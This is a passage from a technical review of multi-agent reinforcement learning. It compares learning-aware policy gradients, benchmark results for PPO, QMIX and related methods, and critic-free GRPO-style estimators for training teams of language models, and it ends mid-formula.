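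Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, derived such a gradient, which they call COALA-PG. The agent plays $B$ games in parallel against the same partner. After each episode, the partner updates its policy on all $B$ games and the next episode begins. The agent keeps its policy parameters fixed throughout, but its policy takes the full history of earlier episodes as input, so it can react to signs of the partner's learning. Its gradient is

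$$\nabla_{\theta_1} J = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_{j=1}^{B} \sum_t \nabla_{\theta_1} \log \pi_1(a_t^j \mid h_t^j) \cdot \frac{1}{B} \Big( G^{j}_{\text{now}} + \sum_{k=1}^{B} G^{k}_{\text{later}} \Big) \Big]$$

where $G^j_{\text{now}}$ is what the agent still earns in the current episode of game $j$, and $G^k_{\text{later}}$ is what it earns in all later episodes of game $k$. An action in one game can't affect the other games until the partner updates, so leaving out their current rewards removes noise without adding bias. After the update it can affect all of them, so their later rewards all count.

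This also keeps the shaping signal from becoming too weak relative to the noise in large batches. A single action has only about $1/B$ of the influence on the partner's update, but the formula adds up the effects of actions in all $B$ games. If the remaining randomness is independent across games, the signal-to-noise ratio of the shaping part doesn't depend on $B$. If the agent credited each action only with later rewards in its own game, the ratio would fall as $1/\sqrt{B}$, so it would be a quarter as large with the 16 games used in the prisoner's dilemma. M-FOS averages later rewards over all games but doesn't divide current rewards by $B$, so it gives current rewards 16 times too much weight.

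Meulemans and colleagues say that plain samples of the COALA-PG gradient are still far too noisy, so they averaged over 128 such sets of parallel games and used generalized advantage estimation. They set $\lambda = 1$, which meant the learned values served only as a baseline. One training run in the prisoner's dilemma took about 1.2 billion rounds.

COALA-PG agents learned to extort ordinary learners by first inducing them to cooperate and then exploiting them towards the end. When 75 per cent of their partners were ordinary learners and the rest were other COALA-PG agents, the COALA-PG agents learned to cooperate with each other, although they weren't told which kind of partner they faced. Learning-aware agents trained with M-FOS, or with the version that ignores the other parallel games, ended up defecting against each other.

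### When the partner learns differently

These methods can fail if the partner doesn't respond as they assume. Suppose the partner in the two-round example has a fixed policy and cooperates 27 per cent of the time whatever happens. Agent 1 loses 0.027 from its extra cooperation and gains nothing. LOQA would still favour the extra cooperation, because its softmax model predicts that the partner will respond. COALA-PG can learn from experience which partners respond, but only if it meets similar partners in training.

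An agent's model of how others learn can still help when it is only roughly right. Foerster and colleagues entered LOLA with exact gradients in a tournament against several other learning algorithms, including Q-learning and WoLF. It earned the highest average return in the prisoner's dilemma but finished near the middle in matching pennies. Exact LOLA requires the game's value functions and the partner's parameters, which an agent facing an unfamiliar system is unlikely to have.

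### When every agent shapes the others

When two LOLA agents learn together, each wrongly assumes that the other is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) describes them as "arrogant" because each expects to shape the other without adapting in return. They can move away from an equilibrium where ordinary learners would stay.

Suppose two robots draw amounts $x$ and $y$ from one power supply. Each gains twice what it draws, and each loses the square of the total, $(x+y)^2$. Ordinary gradient learners settle at a total of 1, where each earns 0 if they draw equal amounts. LOLA adds $4\eta(x+y)$ to each robot's gradient, on the assumption that drawing more will make the other robot draw less. This works against an ordinary learner, but if both robots use LOLA with $\eta = 0.1$, the total rises to 1.25 and each earns −0.31 when they draw equal amounts.

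In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual shaping can work well. Foerster and colleagues paired different learners, all with exact gradients, and also tried a second-order LOLA agent, which assumes that its partner uses LOLA:

| Pair | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ordinary | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA, ordinary | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA, LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA, second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

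Either agent gains by switching from ordinary learning to LOLA, but going one level further makes both worse off.

Meulemans and colleagues propose an explanation for why two LOLA agents cooperate. Each simulates an ordinary learner that starts from the other's actual policy. After a few simulated updates, this learner still behaves much like the real partner, which resists extortion, so cooperation yields more reward. After many updates, it no longer behaves like the real partner and becomes easy to extort. In their tests, LOLA agents that looked many steps ahead tried to extort each other and got little reward. Adding back some of the ordinary gradient against the real partner improved the results.

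COALA-PG has a similar weakness. Groups with only learning-aware agents stayed stuck in mutual defection. These agents update only after a whole series of episodes, so the history available to each agent's policy never shows another agent learning. Their partners' updates are again unexplained changes in the environment. In the mixed groups, the ordinary learners gave them evidence that their behaviour can change a partner.

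If agents model each other explicitly, each also needs a model of the other's model of it, and so on without end. Lin and colleagues suggest writing policies as program code instead of neural networks, so that agents can read each other's policies directly. A language model then revises one agent's code in response to the other's. They tested this on simple coordination games and a small foraging task. The agents no longer have to infer a policy from old behaviour, but they have to disclose their code, and each revision treats the other agent's code as fixed.

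## Which methods do better when they are compared directly?

Researchers can calculate how biased or noisy an estimator is in small games, but in larger ones they usually train several methods on the same tasks and compare the rewards. The rankings have changed repeatedly since 2017, often for reasons that have little to do with the estimator.

### A speaker and a listener

Lowe and colleagues trained six methods on their task with a speaker and a listener. Each method had 10 runs of 25,000 episodes.

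| Method | Listener reaches the target | Average distance from the target | Replay buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 84.0% | 0.13 | Yes |
| DDPG (MADDPG with local critics) | 32.0% | 0.46 | Yes |
| DQN | 24.8% | 0.75 | Yes |
| TRPO | 20.6% | 1.57 | No |
| Actor-critic | 17.2% | 2.07 | No |
| REINFORCE | 13.6% | 3.33 | No |

These results favor learned values, but the estimator may not be the reason, because the methods also differ in other ways. Every method with a replay buffer did better than every method without one. MADDPG and DDPG also learn deterministic policies and update them with the critic's gradient, which REINFORCE can't do. Only the comparison between MADDPG and DDPG changes a single thing, the critic's inputs.

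The number of updates may matter even more. Lowe and colleagues report a batch size of 1,024 episodes for every method except TRPO, which used 50. The paper's wording is ambiguous, but if REINFORCE collected 1,024 new episodes for each update, it made only 24 updates in the whole run. At 25 steps per episode, a method that updates after every 100 stored steps would have made about 6,250. Twenty-four updates might have been too few even with an exact gradient.

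### Nine algorithms on 25 tasks

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) repeated the speaker and listener task in a much broader comparison of nine algorithms on 25 tasks, with five runs each. Methods without a replay buffer use each step only briefly, so they were given ten times as much experience as methods with one. In the speaker and listener task, they trained for 20 million steps and the others for 2 million. Even 2 million is more than three times the number of steps Lowe and colleagues used.

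The table shows five of the tasks. Each score is an algorithm's highest average return at any evaluation during training. IA2C and MAA2C are actor-critic methods without PPO's clipping. IA2C uses a local critic, and MAA2C uses a joint one.

| Algorithm | Speaker and listener | Predator-prey | StarCraft, 10 units | Foraging, 4 agents | Warehouse, 4 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IA2C | −12.6 | 17.4 | 10.7 | 0.93 | 26.3 |
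| Independent PPO | −13.1 | 19.4 | 11.4 | 0.67 | 31.8 |
| MAA2C | −10.7 | 20.0 | 10.4 | 0.95 | 32.5 |
| Multi-agent PPO | −10.7 | 18.5 | 17.8 | 0.70 | 49.4 |
| Independent Q-learning | −18.4 | 22.2 | 13.7 | 0.22 | 0.7 |
| VDN | −16.0 | 24.5 | 18.5 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| QMIX | −11.6 | 31.2 | 18.4 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| MADDPG | −13.6 | 12.5 | 4.0 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| COMA | −30.4 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 0.12 | 1.2 |

In the speaker and listener task, a return of about −17 corresponds to a poor local optimum. Actor-critic learning with a local critic failed in 2017, but it later did about as well as MADDPG when given more experience and tuned settings. The 2017 ranking is therefore poor evidence of what each method can achieve.

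On the foraging and warehouse tasks, IA2C, MAA2C and the two versions of PPO did well, while the other five algorithms did badly. The four that did well learn only state values, which they use to turn sampled rewards into advantages, whereas the other five learn action values. Extra experience can't fully explain the difference, since COMA had as much as multi-agent PPO but still did badly. Papoudakis and colleagues suspect that large networks for joint observations and actions need more frequent rewards than the warehouse provides, but independent Q-learning has no such network and failed too. Perhaps action values stay near zero when rewards are rare and so can't guide the policy, whereas a sampled reward affects the policy as soon as the agent receives it.

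In the warehouse, VDN and QMIX did no better than independent Q-learning, so outdated replay data probably weren't the main problem there either. In predator-prey, where all three again had equal experience, QMIX clearly did best. But in another StarCraft battle, independent Q-learning had the highest average of all nine algorithms.

Some tasks were hard for every estimator. In the version of the Climb Game that Papoudakis and colleagues used, with 25 rounds per episode, playing the best joint action every time would earn 275. All four methods with state values earned 175, or 7 per round, and independent Q-learning averaged 195.

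### PPO in StarCraft, football and Hanabi

*Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) tested independent PPO on 16 StarCraft maps, with some of its settings adjusted for each map. Independent PPO beat QMIX on three difficult maps and was more stable than independent Q-learning, even though it has no theoretical protection against partners that learn.

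Their explanation is that clipping protects the agents from some of the non-stationarity. Without policy clipping, performance was poor, and a lower learning rate did not make up for it. The size of this effect is surprising, because on several hard maps their settings imply only two gradient steps per batch. At the first step all probability ratios are still 1, so clipping can have an effect only at the second.

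They also compared independent PPO with another team's results for multi-agent PPO. In a battle called Corridor, independent PPO won 80 per cent of games and multi-agent PPO won none. But *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) reported a median win rate of 100 per cent for multi-agent PPO in the same battle. Both multi-agent PPO results come from runs of at most 10 million steps. The algorithm uses the same basic estimator in both papers, so implementation details can matter more than the differences between families of methods.

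Yu and colleagues tuned QMIX and MADDPG with searches as large as those for PPO, and they gave QMIX and PPO the same amount of experience in StarCraft. The table gives the median win percentage over six runs in some of the harder battles.

| Battle | Multi-agent PPO | Independent PPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 89.1 | 87.5 | 75.8 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 88.3 | 84.4 | 9.4 |
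| Corridor (6 zealots against 24 zerglings) | 100 | 98.4 | 84.4 |
| 10 mixed units against 12 | 90.6 | 86.7 | 87.5 |
| 27 marines against 30 | 93.8 | 69.5 | 39.1 |

In most of the easier battles, all three methods won more than 90 per cent of games. Single runs could still do much worse. With the hydralisks, for example, independent PPO's win rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points.

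The gap was larger in short scenarios from a football simulator, where PPO scored in 66 to 95 per cent of attempts, depending on the scenario, and QMIX in 3 to 16 per cent. But CDS, which also trains off-policy, reached 58 to 94 per cent in five of the six scenarios using an additional internal reward. QMIX's failure may therefore have more to do with exploration than with outdated values.

The methods were much closer in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. With two players, VDN averaged 23.8 out of 25, while multi-agent PPO and independent PPO both averaged about 24. With five players, multi-agent PPO averaged 23.0, VDN 21.3 and independent PPO 20.8. The VDN figures came from an earlier paper, and each method trained for up to 10 billion steps.

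Yu and colleagues then changed PPO's settings one at a time. Fifteen passes over each batch led to worse policies in StarCraft than 5 or 10, and clipping ranges of at least 0.2 often did worse than 0.05. They suspect that smaller policy changes reduce non-stationarity. Final performance was poor when batches were below a certain size, but increasing them beyond that size brought little benefit and could slow learning. The batch-size results fit the trade-off between noise and the number of updates, though Yu and colleagues did not measure the noise or the drift.

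### Q-learning catches up

*JaxMARL* (2023) compared PPO with VDN and QMIX on nine StarCraft-like battles, five kitchens in the cooking game Overcooked and two simpler tasks, with 10 runs per task. PPO had a clear overall advantage over both. It was also faster, taking 10 minutes for a run of the battles, while Q-learning took an hour. The simulation and the training ran together on a graphics card, using the programming library JAX, and Q-learning's replay buffer slows training there.

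Gallici and colleagues got the opposite result with PQN in the same environments. PQN beat multi-agent PPO and QMIX in the battles, and PQN combined with VDN outperformed PPO and ordinary VDN in Overcooked. In two-player Hanabi it averaged about 24 points, no more than PPO had already achieved in *JaxMARL*, but it learned from fewer games than multi-agent PPO. So the weakness of the older Q-learning methods does not have to come from Q-learning itself.

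PQN's network for the battles matched the QMIX network in *JaxMARL*, but PQN still differed from QMIX in its normalization and multi-step targets. Both studies left out the largest battles because the older methods' buffers didn't fit in memory.

No method wins consistently in more recent comparisons. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) tests methods in a survival game where three agents with different skills must trade food, water and materials. After a billion steps, PQN with VDN and both versions of PPO had similar returns. Multi-agent PPO learned fastest at first but finished lowest. It also traded the most, and its agents learned to pass stone to the teammate who could make swords, which PQN's agents never did. Each method was run only three times, with settings taken mostly from single-agent work.

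In *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator, independent PPO and multi-agent PPO both did well in most scenarios. Independent PPO beat multi-agent PPO in three scenarios, and QMIX beat independent Q-learning in several. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) reports that many algorithms with top results in StarCraft and football can fall behind standard methods on other cooperative tasks.

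### Learning against an opponent

Independent DQN did well in the video game Pong, although a competitive game might be expected to be especially hard for an independent Q-learner with old replay data. In *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021) trained several methods five times each and then had them play one another. Independent DQN came second, close behind DRON, a version of DQN that also models the opponent. No other method, including independent and multi-agent PPO, won more than half its games.

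Lee and colleagues suggest that a Pong player can do well just by following the ball, whatever the opponent does. If so, the opponent's learning changes little about how the agent should play, so old data remain useful. Lee and colleagues did not tune any of the methods, so PPO's poor results may partly reflect unsuitable settings.

Good play in games with hidden information often has to stay random. This puts a greedy Q-learner at a disadvantage because it always chooses the same action in the same situation. In rock-paper-scissors, this makes it completely exploitable, even if its action values are correct. A policy-gradient method can learn the right probabilities directly.

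*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO and two similar policy-gradient methods with four algorithms designed for such games. One of these four was neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which trains a deep Q-network to exploit the opponents' average past behaviour. The comparison used 7,000 training runs on five two-player games, including Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves.

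Each algorithm was tested with 50 combinations of settings per game, with three runs for each combination. The five best combinations were then run 10 more times each, so that a lucky run in the search could not decide the result. Exploitability was computed exactly, so the ranking did not depend on the choice of test opponents. PPO and the two related algorithms did best overall, with little difference between them. NFSP matched them in a few cases but usually had higher exploitability.

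The four specialised algorithms might do better with longer training or other settings. All runs ended after 10 million steps, when exploitability was apparently still falling. Four of the five games are also fairly similar. The policy-gradient methods started from a stronger penalty on predictable play than is usual in single-agent training. Rudolph and colleagues think that earlier studies may have underrated PPO because they did not try such settings.

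### What the comparisons mix together

None of the comparisons after 2017 includes plain REINFORCE. PPO has a critic, and with $\lambda = 0.95$, as in the StarCraft runs of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, its advantage estimates combine sampled rewards with predictions. A win for PPO over QMIX is therefore not a win for sampled returns over learned values. The studies also differ in how much experience and tuning each method got:

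| Comparison | Runs per method and task | Experience | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowe and colleagues | 10 | Equal number of episodes | Mostly the same settings for all methods |
| Papoudakis and colleagues | 5 | Ten times as much without a replay buffer | Search on one task per environment |
| Yu and colleagues (StarCraft) | 6 | Up to 10 million steps each | Searches of equal size |
| Lee and colleagues | 5 | Equal | None |
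| Al Omari and colleagues | 3 | 1 billion steps each | Settings mostly from single-agent work |
| Rudolph and colleagues | 10 in the final round | 10 million steps each | 50 combinations per method and game |

The best way to test the estimator alone is to vary only $\lambda$. Fan and Farina did this in games with hidden information, where relying more on the critic helped multi-agent PPO and hurt independent PPO. The better estimator therefore depended on the critic, even in the same games.

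The closest test of replay is by Gallici and colleagues, who added a buffer to PQN and saw the same final performance. But they used single-agent tasks, where no partner can make the stored data outdated, so a test with learning partners would be more informative.

Batch size is also hard to separate from other factors. When Yu and colleagues split each batch into four parts, multi-agent PPO failed on all the StarCraft maps they selected. Splitting the batch roughly doubles the standard deviation of each gradient estimate, but the agents also make four times as many updates, so their policies can change more between batches. Either effect could explain the failure. Running more environments in parallel can avoid this problem by supplying larger batches without a longer wait for each update.

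If four agents share one network, every step provides four training examples, but an update for one agent also changes the behaviour of the other three. Papoudakis and colleagues found that parameter sharing raised average returns in every environment except the matrix games. The gains were largest where rewards were rare, which suggests that the extra data outweighed any additional non-stationarity.

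Some newer benchmarks control more of these factors. In *R2D-RL* (2026), a simulation of robot football with up to 11 players a side, independent and multi-agent PPO have the same network design and optimization settings, and their critics differ only in their inputs. The comparison with QMIX still changes several factors at once.

### Rewards instead of bias and variance

These benchmarks report returns, win rates or exploitability, but not the bias or variance of the gradient estimates during training. Papoudakis and colleagues attribute COMA's poor results to very high variance in its advantages, but they give no figures for it. Their explanation would fit the earlier calculation, in which COMA's baseline added noise once a policy was nearly deterministic, but an inaccurate critic could produce the same scores.

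Yang and Liu measured gradient noise directly, but only for fixed policies in a one-step game. Kuba and colleagues measured it indirectly during training.

To measure both errors, researchers could pause training at regular intervals, hold all policies fixed and collect enough new episodes to estimate the true gradient accurately. They could then compare this with the estimates the algorithm was using. This takes a lot of data even in the Morning Game. When both agents choose evenly, an estimate from plain returns takes about 5,600 breakfasts to reach a standard error of 0.01, and researchers would have to repeat this at every pause. With a fast simulator, it should be feasible for small teams.

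### Conditions that favour each family

Policy-gradient methods with state-value critics have done best where simulation takes little compute and rewards are rare, as in the warehouse, and where good play requires randomness. They need enough experience for large batches, and in StarCraft they also needed small policy updates.

Value-based methods are attractive when experience is hard to collect. In two tasks with frequent rewards, they outscored multi-agent PPO using a tenth as much experience. VDN and QMIX were slightly ahead in the StarCraft battle with 10 units, and QMIX was far ahead in predator-prey. The advantage isn't dependable, though, since PPO did at least as well as QMIX in most of the battles Yu and colleagues ran with equal experience. With fast parallel simulation, PQN makes Q-learning competitive without a large replay buffer.

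It is less clear which family handles large teams better. QMIX did much worse than multi-agent PPO in the battle with 27 marines, but PQN has not had a comparable test. Multi-agent PPO also had trouble with team size, and its return per agent fell when Al Omari and colleagues added agents to a version of their game without fixed roles. The drop was smaller when each agent received its own reward, as expected if noise from the shared reward was part of the problem. But the agents also competed for food, water and stone, so some of the drop would probably have occurred even without noise in the gradient.

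## Do critic-free estimators hold up in training teams of language models?

Plain REINFORCE was missing from the benchmark comparisons after 2017, but close relatives of it have become the usual way to train language models. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* and found that most methods use sampled returns without a critic and few use bootstrapping.

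### Learning without a critic

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In most training tasks it receives a single reward at the end, for example 1 if its answer to a maths question is correct and 0 otherwise. A critic would have to predict that reward from an unfinished text. The critic is usually another large language model, which uses a lot of memory and computing time, and its early predictions can be poor enough to push the policy's updates in the wrong direction.

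Language models also have an advantage over robots, because a training program can give them exactly the same prompt any number of times. As Yang and colleagues point out, the next state is just the old text plus the new token, so all the randomness comes from the model's own sampling. The average reward of several responses therefore estimates the prompt's value. This estimate comes from the current policy, so it can't be out of date. It also adds little noise, since a baseline averaged over seven other responses gives the advantage only about 14 per cent more variance than an exact baseline would.

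Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds on this idea. The model writes $G$ responses to one prompt, and each response gets the advantage

$$\hat A_g = \frac{R_g - \bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the response gets this same advantage, and the policy update then uses clipping, as in PPO.

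### Where GRPO can add bias

The mean $\bar R$ includes the response's own reward, so it isn't a valid baseline in Williams's sense. The effect is harmless, because

$$R_g - \bar R = \frac{G-1}{G}\,\big(R_g - \text{mean of the other rewards}\big)$$

The average update is therefore $1/G$ too short, or 12.5 per cent with eight responses, but its direction is correct.

Dividing by $\sigma_R$ is a bigger change. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the model succeeds with probability $p$, the standard deviation in a large group is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. GRPO then doubles the gradient for a question that the model answers correctly half the time, and multiplies it by about 10 for one that it answers correctly 1 per cent of the time. Over many questions, training therefore maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of the average success rate $p$, which gives more weight to very hard and very easy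 questions. For any single question, though, the average update still points in the direction that raises $p$.

With more than two possible rewards, even that can fail. Suppose agent 1 in the Morning Game chooses evenly and its partner brings milk 30 per cent of the time. Cereal is then worth 0.9 and pickles 0.7, so the true gradient is +0.05. The average estimates are:

| Group size | Mean subtracted | Mean subtracted, divided by standard deviation |
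|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.025 | −0.048 |
| 8 | 0.044 | −0.013 |
| Very large | 0.050 | 0.049 |

With small groups, GRPO moves the agent towards pickles. When breakfast happens to earn a reward of 3, that reward raises the group's standard deviation, which shrinks its own advantage. The more frequent rewards of 1 for pickles and vodka keep most of theirs. Here, the partner's randomness makes the rewards for cereal so uneven.

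The original GRPO also divides each response's contribution by the response's length. Because the model's policy determines that length, even a constant baseline can then bias the gradient. Clipping the updates adds some bias too, as in PPO. A group in which all rewards are equal provides no learning signal. At a success rate of 5 per cent, this happens in about two thirds of groups of eight.

### From one model to a team

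*LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends GRPO to teams with a shared reward. In its algorithm, MAGRPO, all the models respond simultaneously to their own prompts. This is repeated $G$ times, and each set of joint responses is scored. Every model then gets the same advantage, the joint return minus the group's mean. MAGRPO doesn't clip or divide by the standard deviation, so its gradient estimate is unbiased apart from the factor $(G-1)/G$. Amato classifies it as the REINFORCE scheme of Peshkin and colleagues with a group baseline.

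If all the models update together, as in that scheme, the sampled returns and the group's mean both reflect the partners' current behaviour. The remaining problem is noise from the partners' choices, which even a perfectly accurate mean can't remove.

Long conversations make the baseline less accurate. After the first turn, the $G$ conversations contain different messages, so the models no longer respond to the same prompt. *MAS-OPD* (2026) points out that ordinary GRPO ignores these differences when it compares the conversations. Suppose the team succeeds 80 per cent of the time from the point that half of the conversations have reached, and 20 per cent of the time from the point that the other half have reached. The group's mean is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.3 for both halves. Using it instead of each half's own success rate raises the mean squared advantage from 0.16 to 0.25, but adds no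 bias as long as the algorithm only subtracts the mean.

Liu and colleagues tested MAGRPO on two writing tasks with pairs of 1.7-billion-parameter models. In the first, one model wrote a short summary of a Reddit post and the other wrote a detailed one. In the second, the two models expanded the abstract of a scientific paper into an introduction. The table gives the team's return as a percentage of the maximum and the speed in tokens per second.

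| Method | Summary: return | Summary: speed | Introduction: return | Introduction: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 36.7 | 64 | 44.9 | 65 |
| Two models in parallel, untrained | 23.2 | 186 | 59.6 | 191 |
| One after the other, untrained | 21.7 | 99 | 87.7 | 86 |
| One round of discussion, untrained | 22.3 | 100 | 76.6 | 95 |
| MAGRPO | 94.5 | 202 | 93.1 | 194 |

A critic-free estimator was clearly good enough here, but the other methods were not trained on this reward. The episodes were also short, and the reward was easy to learn. It measured the lengths of the two texts, how many words they shared, and how many transition words they used.

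### Different roles, different baselines

GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, but *Stronger-MAS* (2025) notes that prompts in a team of models differ by role and by turn. Its algorithm, AT-GRPO, therefore groups responses separately for each agent and turn. On planning tasks, accuracy rose from a baseline of 14 to 47 per cent to 96.0 to 99.5 per cent. Average gains were 3.87 to 7.62 per cent in coding and 9.0 to 17.93 per cent in maths. These gains come from the whole training system, so they don't measure the benefit of the grouping alone.

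According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) established that unchanged GRPO is unstable in multi-agent training. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) describes the fix in *Dr. MAS* as normalising each agent's advantages with that agent's own reward statistics.

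Agents with a shared reward can have different reward statistics because they don't all take part in every attempt. Suppose a main model consults a helper in 10 per cent of its attempts, usually when it is stuck. The team succeeds in 10 per cent of those attempts and in 90 per cent of the others, so the overall mean is 0.82. Using 0.82 as the helper's baseline makes 90 per cent of its advantages strongly negative. After division by the overall standard deviation, the helper's mean squared advantage is about 4.1, whereas with its own mean and standard deviation it would be 1. If the helper can't influence when the main model consults it, using the overall mean adds only noise, but noise of this size could well make training unstable.

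Some systems avoid the problem of changing partners by training only one model. *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025) found that, on tasks involving web search and other tools, training a main agent and its sub-agents together worked better than training only the main agent. Both worked better than a single-agent system. The benefit of better partners apparently outweighed the added non-stationarity. Synchronising the agents' data made training more stable because it kept the data closer to the current policies.

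### Counterfactual credit

A shared reward gives a model credit even when its message made no difference. Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization (CCPO), which Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, introduced in March 2026, compares the team's reward with the reward it would have earned without agent $i$:

$$\Delta_i = R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\neg i}$$

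This is similar to difference rewards and COMA, but CCPO gets the second term by running the team again without the agent, so it needs no critic. In the experiments, a Thinker wrote out reasoning and a Solver used it to answer a maths question. For the Thinker, $R_{\neg i}$ is the reward when the Solver answers alone. Without the Solver there would be no answer, so the Solver instead learns from a combination of the team's result and its own solo result.

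Li and colleagues prove that subtracting $R_{\neg i}$ adds no bias if $R_{\neg i}$ doesn't depend on what the agent just wrote. The Solver's solo attempt meets this condition, so the Thinker's average gradient is the same as with the shared reward. The shared reward reinforces useless reasoning after a lucky success, but those updates cancel out on average. So for the Thinker, the subtraction itself can help only by reducing noise.

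It often won't reduce noise by much. Suppose the team answers a question correctly with probability 0.78 and the Solver alone with probability 0.70, and that rewards are 0 or 1. The mean squared size of the Thinker's learning signal is then:

| Signal | Mean square |
|---|---|
| Team's reward | 0.78 |
| Team's reward minus one solo result | 0.39 |
| Team's reward minus the team's average | 0.17 |

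One solo attempt is a very noisy baseline, and it is better than no baseline only if the team succeeds more than half the time. If the algorithm also subtracts the group's mean, as GRPO does, the solo result only adds noise. The Solver's combined signal, or the way CCPO rescales its rewards, could still improve learning, but the theorem doesn't cover either.

The results were mixed. The table compares GRPO with shared rewards and with CCPO rewards. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

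| Model (both roles) | MATH500: shared | MATH500: CCPO | AMC23: shared | AMC23: CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

CCPO scored higher on MATH500 with all four models, but with 500 questions each score has a standard error of about 2 points. AMC23 has only 40 questions, so the larger differences there amount to four to six answers. With a different optimizer, GSPO, and the model OLMo 3, the shared reward scored 87.0 per cent on MATH500 and CCPO scored 84.4 per cent. CCPO also used more computation because it needs the extra solo attempts.

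### Critics return for longer tasks

The group that developed MAGRPO later argued for critics. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, start from the cost of sampling. To compare like with like in a long conversation, each of $n$ models has to write $K$ responses at every point the conversation reaches. With $H$ turns, the number of responses is

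$$N = \frac{nK(K^H - 1)}{K - 1}$$

Two models with $K = 4$ need 8 responses for one turn and 680 for four turns.

Liu and colleagues state that sampling the full tree reduces the variance of the gradient estimate at turn $t$ (counting from 0) by a factor of $K^{H-t}$, which is 256 at the first of four turns when $K=4$. This overstates the reduction because it treats all the final outcomes as independent, when the 256 conversations contain only four different first responses. If half of the variance comes from the choice of the first response, at least an eighth of the original variance remains, so sampling the full tree is even less worthwhile than their formula implies.

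A critic can estimate the value of a conversation without sampling its continuations. Liu and colleagues built CoLLM-CC, which has one joint critic for the whole team, and CoLLM-DC, which has a local critic for each model. The critics in both are trained on one-step temporal-difference errors. They estimate state values, so they don't need the models' next responses as inputs and avoid having to evaluate an enormous number of possible texts. Both versions empty the buffer before each episode, so they keep no old data.

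The researchers compared the joint critic and the local critics with MAGRPO on writing, coding and Minecraft building tasks. All three methods performed about equally well on the writing tasks, which are short and have frequent rewards. The joint critic did best on the coding tasks, where rewards are sparse, and on the longer Minecraft tasks. In both, MAGRPO needed many more samples and the local critics had trouble converging.

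Liu and colleagues attribute the problems with local critics to non-stationarity, which fits the earlier evidence that joint critics are easier to keep accurate. But the local critics also had less information about how far the task had progressed, which could make their values harder to learn even if their partners' policies were fixed. Training the local critics with fixed partners would separate the two explanations.

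### A critic that tracks beliefs

The joint critic in CoLLM-CC must infer the state of the task from long conversations. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed BCMAAC, which gives the critic a summary instead. For each model, a small recurrent network tracks structured information, such as resources the model has seen and messages it has received. The network is also trained to predict hidden facts about the task and the partner's actions, using correct answers from the simulator. Its output, the belief context, goes to both the model and the joint critic.

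They compared BCMAAC with the existing joint critic and with a single model trained with a critic, over five runs. The table gives success rates in per cent, or answer-matching scores for the two web search tasks.

| Task | Single model | Joint critic | BCMAAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering resources (Minecraft) | 70.1 | 78.4 | 92.8 |
| Building a bridge (Minecraft) | 30.1 | 80.6 | 94.4 |
| Searching in several languages | 51.9 | 45.1 | 53.2 |
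| Combining several sources | 19.7 | 47.6 | 58.5 |
| Operating a simulated phone | 55.8 | 59.2 | 77.5 |
| Managing files | 66.9 | 58.9 | 73.0 |

BCMAAC did best on all six tasks, and removing either kind of prediction made it worse. Predicting the partner's actions mattered most for the bridge task, where the models build from opposite sides. But the belief context also helps the models choose their actions, so the gains may not come from better value estimates. The test sets were also small, with only three maps for the bridge task. The comparison didn't include a critic-free method.

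Chen and colleagues also prove that the gradient stays unbiased when a baseline computed from the belief contexts is subtracted from the sampled return. BCMAAC itself uses the one-step temporal-difference error instead, which the proof doesn't cover, so its gradient can be biased, for instance if the summary leaves out something that matters later.

### DICE combines critics and groups

In *DICE*, published in June 2026, Xie, Zhou and colleagues use both kinds of estimate. (Their method is unrelated to DiCE, the technique for higher derivatives.) Its main aim is to make a team settle on one way of coordinating, which it encourages by rewarding some randomness in the agents' policies. The version that trains the language models, DICE-FT, gives each response token the advantage

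$$\tilde A_i = w_i\,(Q_i - V_i) + 0.5\,\hat A_{\text{group}}$$

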